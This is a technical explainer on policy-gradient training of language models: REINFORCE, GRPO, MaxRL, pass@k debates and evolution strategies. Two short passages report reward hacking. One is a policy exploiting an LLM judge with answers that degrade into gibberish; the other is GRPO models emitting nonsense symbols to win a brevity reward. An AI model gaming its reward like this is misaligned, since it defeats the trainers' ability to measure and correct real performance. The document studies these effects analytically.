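∇*p* is usually small when success is rare, so a large weight on hard problems may only restore the balance between problems. Suppose each problem has one correct response with its own logit. The slope of *p* with respect to that logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0099 for a hard problem with a pass rate of 0.01 and 0.25 for a medium one with a pass rate of 0.5. REINFORCE pushes the hard problem's logit about 25 times less than the medium one's, and GRPO pushes it about 5 times less. Sampling until success pushes it about twice as much, the same ratio as cross-entropy.

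The figure of 10 for GRPO assumes a very large group. With 16 responses and a pass rate of 0.01, 85% of groups contain no successful response, and GRPO's average weight is only 3.7.

Davis and Recht don't think the choice of function matters in principle. All the functions have the same best policy for a single problem, and a flexible enough model would maximise all of them across many problems by answering everything correctly. They compare choosing between REINFORCE and GRPO to choosing between two standard classifier losses, where the better one varies by task, and they see no reason to prefer any function to plain *p*. In a finite training run, however, the weights affect which problems the model learns first, and possibly which ones it never learns.

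### Approaching log p with a fixed number of samples

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the case for log *p* and proposes a method called MaxRL. It starts from the series

log *p* = −[(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − *p*)^*k* equals 1 − pass@*k*, taking gradients gives

∇log *p* = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most when success is rare, because a hard problem's pass@100 can rise noticeably while its pass@1 hardly moves.

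MaxRL's basic estimator is the rule above that divides by *K*, with no update if every response fails. The paper proves that this gives exactly the first *N* terms of the series on average. Whenever at least one response passes, the average update is ∇log *p*. That happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the weight on ∇*p* is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*) / *p*

At a pass rate of 0.01, MaxRL multiplies the gradient of the pass rate, on average, by 14.9 with 16 responses, 72 with 128 and almost exactly 100 with 1,024. The factor for log *p* is 100. More samples make the gradient estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective it maximizes closer to log *p*.

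Dividing by the number of successes doesn't make them more frequent, though. For a problem with one correct response and a pass rate of 0.01, the noise scale is 99 responses for REINFORCE and about 92 for MaxRL with groups of 16. The reweighting changes how much a success on this problem counts relative to successes on others, but hardly changes how many attempts the learner needs to get one.

In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward, divided by that average, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 3 and each incorrect one −1, compared with 1.73 and −0.58 in GRPO. Skipping all-wrong groups in this version removes one term from the series, which lowers the weight for 16 responses from 14.9 to 14.0.

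### How well it works

In the clearest test, researchers trained an image classifier from scratch on ImageNet, a task for which the supervised gradient is available. The classifier sampled categories for each image and received a reward of 1 for the right one. With 1,000 categories, its pass rate started at about 0.001. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to ordinary cross-entropy training. GRPO improved but did worse than MaxRL, and REINFORCE made almost no progress.

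REINFORCE probably failed here more because of small gradients than because of noise. At the start of training, its average gradient is about a thousandth of the supervised one, and the highest learning rate tried was only ten times the standard value. According to the paper, training from scratch may also explain the failure. Sampling takes unusually little compute in this task because the classifier computes the probabilities of all the categories at once, whereas a language model has to generate a whole response for each sample.

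The other experiments had no supervised gradient to compare against. In one, a network with 3 million parameters learned to navigate mazes after a short supervised stage. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and 128 samples. In a longer run with 128 samples per maze, MaxRL solved 84.4% of test mazes in one attempt, while GRPO solved 39.6%. A method designed to directly improve pass@*k* reached 74.5%.

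MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear with less training data. A 360-million-parameter language model trained on the same school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes. GRPO and REINFORCE peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

The largest models tested were Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 responses per problem. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's.

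The paper's claimed gain of up to 20 times for these models is in the efficiency of repeated sampling after training, with a perfect checker to pick out a correct response. Under those conditions, MaxRL was between 2.3 and 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO, depending on the model and benchmark. The claim does not cover the models' accuracy or the computation needed to train them. The gain could save a lot of computation in formal proof, where a program can verify each attempt, but it doesn't help someone who reads a single answer and can't check it.

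Log *p* is not necessarily the best target. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studied a family of methods with weights of 1/*p*^γ. Setting γ to 0 gives REINFORCE, 1 gives log *p*, and larger values favour hard problems even more. If 1 of 16 responses is correct, the method multiplies that response's score function by 1/16 when γ is 0, by 1 when γ is 1 and by 8.5 when γ is 2. A large multiplier makes the whole update for that problem depend on one response, which may have reached its answer by luck. Zheng calculated how the noise grows with γ and concluded that the best value depends on the noise, the measure of success and how easily each problem's pass rate can change, but ran no training experiments to test this.

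### What incorrect responses add

Pure guess-and-check discards failures, while REINFORCE with a baseline makes them less likely. On average, making failures less likely pushes the policy in the same direction as making successes more likely, so the difference between the methods is less important than it looks.

We already know that the average score function of a correct response is ∇*p*/*p*. The average over all responses is zero, so the average for an incorrect response must be −∇*p*/(1 − *p*). Moving away from an incorrect response therefore raises the pass rate on average. With a baseline *b*, the average update splits into two parts:

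(1 − *b*)∇*p* from correct responses + *b*∇*p* from incorrect responses = ∇*p*

If the baseline equals the pass rate, failures contribute a larger share of the average update as they become rarer. Their share is 1% at a pass rate of 0.01, 50% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.9.

A single failure gives little information about which answer is right. If the model in the "7 × 8" example samples 54, moving away from it changes the logits by −0.5 for 54, +0.3 for 56 and +0.2 for 63, which also raises the logit of the other wrong answer. Only the average update over both kinds of failure lowers the logits of both 54 and 63.

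Xiong and colleagues measured how much failures help in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, using 4 responses per problem. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Guess-and-check | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Guess-and-check with PPO's ratio and clipping | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
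| REINFORCE, marks of 1 and −1, no baseline | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The Qwen column is weak evidence because Qwen also improved when its answers were marked at random. On Llama, GRPO gained 15.3 points and the better version of guess-and-check gained 14.5, so learning only from successes achieved about 95% of GRPO's gain. It also beat REINFORCE without a baseline, which did use the failures.

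Guess-and-check also learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of its policy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, had fallen much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues think the model was no longer trying enough different solutions. When they changed the clipping to allow larger increases in a token's probability, entropy stayed steadier and the later results improved, which supports their explanation.

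One likely cause of the falling entropy is that guess-and-check keeps training on problems the model has already solved. If every response is correct, GRPO makes no update, but guess-and-check still makes the sampled responses more likely, including their particular wording and methods. These updates average to zero, since *p* can't rise above 1, but random sampling reinforces some responses more than others, and those are more likely to be sampled again in the next round.

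Training on failed responses can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues trained Llama using REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, and tested the effect of removing different groups of responses. Removing problems on which every response was wrong gave the largest improvement, and also removing those on which every response was right helped slightly more. The resulting method matched GRPO, scoring 28.5% on Llama and 56.4% on Qwen. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added very little.

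They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores all-wrong groups, which they say make gradients noisy and misleading. Noise is the more plausible fault, because moving away from failures is correct on average, at least for the first update on each batch. But subtracting the group average also gives every response in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, so it is puzzling that the version that made only this change earned no more reward than plain REINFORCE.

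Policy gradient does more than keep the responses that pass, because it also learns from failures. Learning from failures mostly makes the search more stable, and it doesn't give the learner a correct response that the learner hasn't sampled.

### One mark for a whole attempt

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, criticized this kind of training in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagined a model making 100 attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He argued that a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after solving a problem would review which parts had gone well.

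He is right about what happens to a single attempt, and MaxRL strengthens the effect. If three of 100 attempts succeed, each token of a successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.97 with the average reward as the baseline and 32 with MaxRL.

On average, however, outcome rewards still discourage a wrong turn that makes success less likely, as with the faulty step earlier, even if the trainer discards every failure. Suppose the model takes a detour with probability 0.3. Each successful attempt that contains the detour pushes its logit up by 0.7, and each one without it pushes the logit down by 0.3. If the detour is harmless, 30% of successful attempts contain it and the pushes cancel. If it reduces the chance of success and appears in only 10% of successful attempts, the average push is −0.2.

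This cancellation is unreliable with only three successes. All three would contain the harmless detour 2.7% of the time, and none of them would 34% of the time. Karpathy's complaint is therefore best understood as he put it, as one about noise. The results from Xiong and colleagues and the MaxRL experiments show that models can learn a good deal despite that noise, but Xiong and colleagues trained on responses of at most 4,096 tokens. An agent that works for hours before it gets a score would face more noise.

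His image of the straw is also accurate. A right-or-wrong mark on a problem with a 3% pass rate carries about 0.19 bits of information on average, so 100 attempts supply at most about 19 bits. MaxRL and GRPO cannot add information, because they only reweight the same marks.

Marking each step would supply more information, but Karpathy explained why this is difficult. Nobody has a simple automatic test for a half-finished solution, so developers ask another language model to judge it, and the policy learns to exploit the judge. In one case he described, the reward suddenly rose to its maximum because the judge was giving perfect scores to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". He thought training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. PPO's critic is a less ambitious alternative, since it assigns credit within a response but can leave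 the final mark to a checker.

Karpathy said that imitating people was much worse than reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning can discover solutions no person would have thought of. Supervised fine-tuning also has a version of the fault he described. If a written solution contains a pointless step, training makes that step more likely along with the rest.

### Who supplies the target

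Supervised fine-tuning, guess-and-check and REINFORCE all multiply the score function of a response by a number and move the weights along the result. When the model writes a correct response itself, backpropagation computes the same gradient as it would if a teacher had supplied the text.

Supervised learning trains the model on responses from a person or a dataset, which can include responses the model would almost never have produced. In guess-and-check, the model proposes the responses itself, and the checker can only accept or reject them.

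The model's sampling probabilities therefore also determine which correct responses it learns from. Suppose the checker for "7 × 8" accepts both "56", which the model samples with probability 0.25, and "fifty-six", with probability 0.05. An average step of size 1 along ∇log *p* raises the logit of "56" by 0.58 and that of "fifty-six" by 0.12. "56" goes from 5 times as likely as "fifty-six" to 8 times as likely, although the checker rewards both equally. In supervised learning, a teacher who wanted the answer in words could have written "fifty-six" as the label.

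Training a model on its own responses also has an advantage. A model trained only on solutions written by others practises continuing correct text, but when it works alone it has to continue from its own mistakes, which can lead to situations the training text never covered, where it makes more mistakes. A model trained on its own attempts practises in the situations it gets into, and some of its successful attempts will include recovering from an error.

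The drawback is that the method depends on the pass rate, whatever weights are chosen. Davis and Recht conclude that no version of policy gradient can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

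## How a pretrained model changes the guessing

Most language models can already solve some problems before reinforcement learning begins, because pretraining has shaped their guesses. The REINFORCE update multiplies the reward by the score function whether the network starts with random or pretrained weights. Pretraining changes the distribution from which the model samples its guesses, and therefore how often a guess earns a reward.

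### From random typing to a usable pass rate

Suppose a solution to a problem is 200 tokens long and the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. A model that chose every token uniformly at random would produce this solution with probability 1/50,000²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰. Now suppose a pretrained model gives the solution's tokens a geometric mean probability of 90%. It would produce the solution with probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is more than 10⁹³⁰ times as likely, but the model would still need about 1.4 billion attempts on average to produce the solution once.

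The wait is usually much shorter because the checker accepts any response with the right answer. Suppose the model is certain of 170 of the 200 tokens, and each of the other 30 is an even choice between two options. Any one path then has probability 0.5^30, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is close to the previous figure. But if 25 of the choices are between equivalent wordings and only 5 affect the answer, there are 2^25 correct paths, or about 34 million. Together they have a probability of 0.5^5, or 3%. At that pass rate, a group of 16 responses contains at least one success 40% of the time.

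Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, contrast starting from a pretrained model with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch. Language has so many more possible actions than Go that a model starting from scratch would almost never earn a reward. They also see a drawback to starting from a pretrained model. Responses that differ greatly from what the model would normally write are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training tends to keep the model close to where it began.

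### Searching within a response

A model can also search within a single response. Each token depends on the text so far, including the results of earlier steps, so the model can try an approach, check it and try another before answering.

Yue and colleagues print an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, meaning one without reinforcement learning. The problem, from the 2024 AIME, is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. The model's first attempt gave −88/3 residents. It wrote that the number could not be negative and started again, but reached the false equation 900 = 1,924. Its third attempt gave the correct answer, 73.

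Such checking can raise the pass rate substantially while adding few steps. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. Without checking, it solves the problem 17% of the time. Now suppose it catches 80% of its mistakes, redoes the step each time, and never rejects a correct step. Each step then ends up right 92% of the time, and the pass rate rises to 66%. This takes 6.6 steps on average, including the redone ones. Independent attempts would need six complete solutions, or 30 steps, to do as well, plus an outside checker to recognise a correct one.

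REINFORCE assigns one reward to the whole response, including any false starts. If responses that check their work succeed more often, training can therefore strengthen the habit of checking, but it can also weaken it. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Base models sometimes produce these words even where their probability is low. GRPO gradually eliminated these low-probability uses, and accuracy levelled off and then collapsed.

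Rewarding randomness in general made the collapse come sooner, because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost". Huang and colleagues therefore protected rare tokens selectively. Their method treats a token as noise if its probability is below 2% of the most likely token's, and penalises the policy for suppressing the other rare tokens after a failure. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods.

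### Which tokens change

To find out what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared models token by token in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They used four pairs of models, each made up of a Qwen base model and a version of it trained with GRPO or PPO. The base model answered the MATH-500 problems, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the trained model the same preceding text and recorded which token it would have chosen next.

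| Base model and training | Different choice, within the base model's top five | Different choice, outside the top five | Average rank of the new choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

The trained model's top choice was usually the same as the base model's, and where it differed, it was typically the base model's second choice. The differences occurred mainly where the base model was uncertain, with entropy roughly 8 to 13 times as high as at other positions.

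Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write, but used the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, which is almost guaranteed because the replacements produce the text that the trained model would have written. Random replacements from the base model's top 20 tokens did no better than the base model, so changing the text is not enough by itself to improve accuracy.

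A more informative test replaced the base model's tokens with the trained model's only where the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, whether or not the models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy on the 7B GRPO pair, came close on the PPO pair and gave substantial gains on the other two. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a fairly good guide to where the important choices are, though the trained model still had to supply the tokens.

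The ReasonMaxxer paper concludes that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model already has and doesn't teach new abilities. ReasonMaxxer is a training method that uses less compute, built to test whether the full training process is necessary. It samples 20 responses to each of 150 problems, keeps 50 problems with both correct and incorrect responses, and trains a small add-on to the model only at high-entropy tokens. At other tokens, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

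On Qwen2.5-7B, ReasonMaxxer raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2% for about $5. Two published models trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300.

The method that Akgül and colleagues call "RL-free" is a policy-gradient update applied to a few chosen tokens, using one batch of responses from the starting model. At those tokens, it multiplies the log-probability by an advantage calculated from right-or-wrong marks. The result suggests that much of the usual gain doesn't need repeated rounds of sampling, but it doesn't show that policy gradients are unnecessary. Including incorrect responses also helped. With only correct responses, the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score rose from 29.8% to 39.8%, compared with 50.2% for the full method.

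The step from token choices to abilities is the weakest part of the argument. Changing 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token response means changing 20 of them. If the base model gives each new token a probability of 0.2, it will make all 20 choices about once in 10^14 responses. It would almost never write the full response, even though each token is reasonably likely. Other correct responses might be more likely, so we need to know how often the base model produces any correct response.

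### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue and colleagues measured this with pass@*k*. If reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, a trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve even in many attempts. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics benchmarks. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also tested programming and visual mathematics.

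The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

The curves can cross because pass@1 measures the average success rate of a single attempt, while pass@*k* measures the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% pass rate on every problem, while a trained model has a 90% pass rate on six problems out of ten and zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 54% and the base model 5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 96%.

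Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows its results on other problems from the same source and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Same source, pass@1 | Same source, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
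| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points on the first set of problems but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. In a comparison of six algorithms, three of the trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on these problems, so base models don't always overtake trained ones as attempts increase. The better-supported finding is that training helped a great deal with one attempt and very little with 256.

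A loss of variety may be part of the explanation, but raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap. The training objective may matter too, since MaxRL gained more from repeated sampling than GRPO did. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model at every number of attempts. It learned from solutions that it might not have found itself.

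Later experiments found similar patterns on a smaller scale. In Verma's *What Broke & Why*, training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5B Qwen model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper still concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

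### Guessing, memorisation and finite samples

A high pass@*k* can come from luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and the pass@*k* curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 AIME problems looked similar. They also read the correct responses to the hardest of these. The base model had solved seven, and five of the six clear cases included at least one sound solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

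But judging solutions by hand is difficult. Yue and colleagues print two responses as examples of correct reasoning, and one of them, the base model's answer of 73 to the problem about the town, contains two arithmetic errors. It gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905, and the final answer is correct only because these errors cancel.

Lucky successes can also harm training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a hard geometry problem on which a model earned full marks by writing only the answer. In its experiments with training on one problem at a time, hard problems gave the most erratic results, and many reduced accuracy on other problems.

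Memorisation would favour the base model in these comparisons. If its training data included a test's answers, it may produce them in a few of its many attempts, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to add. This is a particular concern for Qwen models on MATH-500, where *Reasoning or Memorization?* found strong signs of contamination. The concern also applies to the token study.

The number of samples limits what anyone can conclude. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so every correct response has some chance of being sampled. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its pass rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A base model with a pass rate of one in 10,000 would fail all 1,024 attempts 90% of the time. If training raised that rate to 50%, the same change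 could be described as a new ability or as the selection of an old one.

### Training for longer

Many of the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested had short training runs, which Akgül and colleagues estimated at roughly 100 steps. In 2025, NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with measures to keep its responses varied. Its developers argued that longer training could enable a model to solve problems that the starting model failed even after many attempts.

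Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, checked ProRL's released models problem by problem. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 16,384 per puzzle in a collection called Reasoning Gym. The table shows the number of problems solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
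| ProRL, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, because a problem with a very low pass rate may or may not yield a success in a given sample. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why ProRL's second version lost more than three times as many problems as it gained.

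Results varied widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the success rate from 12% to 96% with one attempt, but the models with and without this training both reached 100% with 2,048. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL raised the success rate from 4% to 28% with one attempt but lowered it from 40% to 30% with 1,024. On three other puzzles, the ProRL model did better even at the largest number of attempts tested. These exceptions support ProRL's claim that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but for most problems the training made the model more reliable at what it could already solve.

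The losses may occur because a problem with a very low pass rate produces almost no updates, while training on other problems keeps changing the shared weights. Nothing then corrects the model if its rare successes on that problem disappear.

### How selection can accumulate

Davis and Recht's analysis shows that an algorithm can't learn from a problem on which the current model never succeeds. It doesn't prove that selection can never take a model beyond its starting point, because each update changes the current model and with it the responses it will sample next. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the result when it describes the analysis as a formal proof that the base model's latent ability limits reinforcement learning.

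Suppose a hard problem requires ten unusual steps, and the base model takes each one with probability 0.1. Its pass rate is one in ten billion, so training on this problem alone would almost never produce a correct response to reinforce. Suppose the training set also includes ten easier problems, each requiring a different one of the steps. The model passes each of these 10% of the time, and ordinary training might raise that to 90%. If the model then takes each step with probability 0.9 on the hard problem too, its pass rate there becomes 0.9^10, or about 35%. Training can therefore make a response common that the base model would almost never produce, even though the algorithm only reinforces responses the model has produced.

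This works only if the model learns steps from the easier problems that it can use on the hard one, and that it needs there. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* gives a proof for one such case, moving from shorter tasks to longer ones.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) measured accumulation in a task where a program could check every step. They invented a language in which certain strings contract to single letters. For example, *ae* becomes *c* and *bc* becomes *a*. They pretrained a small network on chains of single contractions and their opposites, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, a chain of single contractions wouldn't fit within this limit.

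The pretrained network failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. After GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although training had included only easier ones. Early successes relied on single contractions. After about 5,000 training iterations, the network increasingly combined steps, for instance by turning *bae* directly into *a*. By about 12,500 iterations, these shortcuts outnumbered single contractions, and by the end the network had already used most of them at an earlier checkpoint.

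Guess-and-check improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, and many more of its shortcuts were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to its discarding failed responses. When an invalid step appears in a successful response, guess-and-check reinforces it, but GRPO also takes into account how often the step appears in failed responses to the same problem. With unlimited samples, guess-and-check would also become less likely to use steps that reduce the chance of success, so GRPO probably does better here because it makes better use of limited samples.

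The shortcuts still depended heavily on pretraining, and emerged reliably only if the data contained long runs of contractions. A network pretrained on data with a similar share of contractions, but more scattered, developed far fewer.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After supervised training on single simplifications, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the token limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that neither stage of training had required.

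Both experiments were designed so that the usual method would not fit within the token limit. The starting models might have solved more of the hard problems with a higher limit, so the results show only that training added a shorter way of solving them. Still, these are the clearest measurements showing that selection can accumulate, and memorised test answers can't explain the results in the invented language.

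*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests when accumulation is likely. Reinforcement learning extended what a 7-billion-parameter model could do when it had to look up several pieces of information in sequence, but not on plain reasoning problems. The gain was small, a net change of +4, compared with −4 for supervised training on matched data. The paper suggests that the look-up tasks let the model combine strategies it already used occasionally.

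Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a teacher. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of the model's ability, then trained the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit and continued with GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain must come from the teacher's solutions, so the result shows how to get past problems with no successes, but it doesn't show that selection alone is enough.

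A high score on hard mathematics can't settle the question either, unless the developer has disclosed the full training recipe. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell how much of the performance comes from policy gradients and how much from pretraining, supervised examples or other methods.

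## A direct test: training language models without their gradients

One way to separate the contribution of policy gradients from that of pretraining is to keep the same pretrained model, problems and rewards, but train without gradients. If backpropagating through the model's log-probabilities matters a great deal, this training should be much slower or fail. Evolution strategies make the test possible, and since September 2025 several groups have used them to train language models with billions of weights.

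### One update, step by step

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simplified version of the method that Salimans and colleagues had applied to robots and Atari games. One update takes four steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the model. To every weight of each copy, add σ times a random number from a standard normal distribution. The full list of random numbers for copy *n* is ε*n*.
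2. Have every copy answer the training questions, always choosing its most probable next token, and record its average reward.
3. Subtract the mean of the *N* rewards from each reward and divide by their standard deviation. This gives each copy a score *Z*n.
4. Discard the copies and update the original model:

new weights = old weights + α × (1/*N*) × Σ *Z*n ε*n*

Suppose three copies answer 62%, 60% and 58% of the questions correctly. Their scores are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the random numbers for one weight are 0.5, −1.2 and −0.8, their weighted average is 0.53, so that weight rises by 0.53α. The same calculation applies to every other weight, whether or not it affected the answers.

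Like weight perturbation, evolution strategies are a form of REINFORCE in which the action is the choice of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives the update this way, with ε/σ as the score function.

| | REINFORCE | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Every token | Every weight, once per copy |
| Reward multiplies | The gradient of the response's log-probability | The perturbation |
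| Backpropagation | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies need little memory, because the computer keeps only the seed of each copy's random numbers and regenerates them for the update.

### The Countdown results

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the goal is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, with the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 and the target 950, one solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They trained seven models on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. Every run used 30 copies, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. The table shows accuracy in percent. For GRPO, it shows the better result from two group sizes.

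| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies achieved the highest accuracy on every model. All methods used the same total number of scored responses, about 3 million per run if every copy of the model answered all 200 puzzles at each of the 500 updates. Matching the number of responses gave reinforcement learning more computing time, because it also has to backpropagate. In most cases evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning's accuracy with less than a fifth of the responses.

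Evolution strategies used one setting throughout, while PPO and GRPO were each tuned separately for every model. This also seems to favor reinforcement learning, but the tuning covered only four combinations of two learning rates and two strengths of a penalty for drifting away from the original model's output. It did not include training without the penalty.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, using only two example questions. With a weak penalty or none, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output a few nonsensical symbols, which earned a high reward for brevity. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this, and their results varied much less between runs.

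### Repeating the comparison

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran the comparison with the same evolution-strategies code and a different implementation of GRPO. They used two small models and four tasks, and gave both methods the same number of responses per update. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. On the two models that both groups trained on Countdown, the largest change was in GRPO's accuracy:

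| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu | Evolution strategies, Abdi | GRPO, Qiu | GRPO, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 53.0 | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 37.6 |

Abdi and colleagues reported the best accuracy reached during each run, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But choosing the best checkpoint is unlikely to explain why GRPO did almost four times as well on the Qwen model in their runs as in Qiu and colleagues'. Qiu and colleagues' GRPO runs were probably far from the best the method can do. Abdi and colleagues describe evolution strategies as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but the gap is 22 points on the Llama model in this table.

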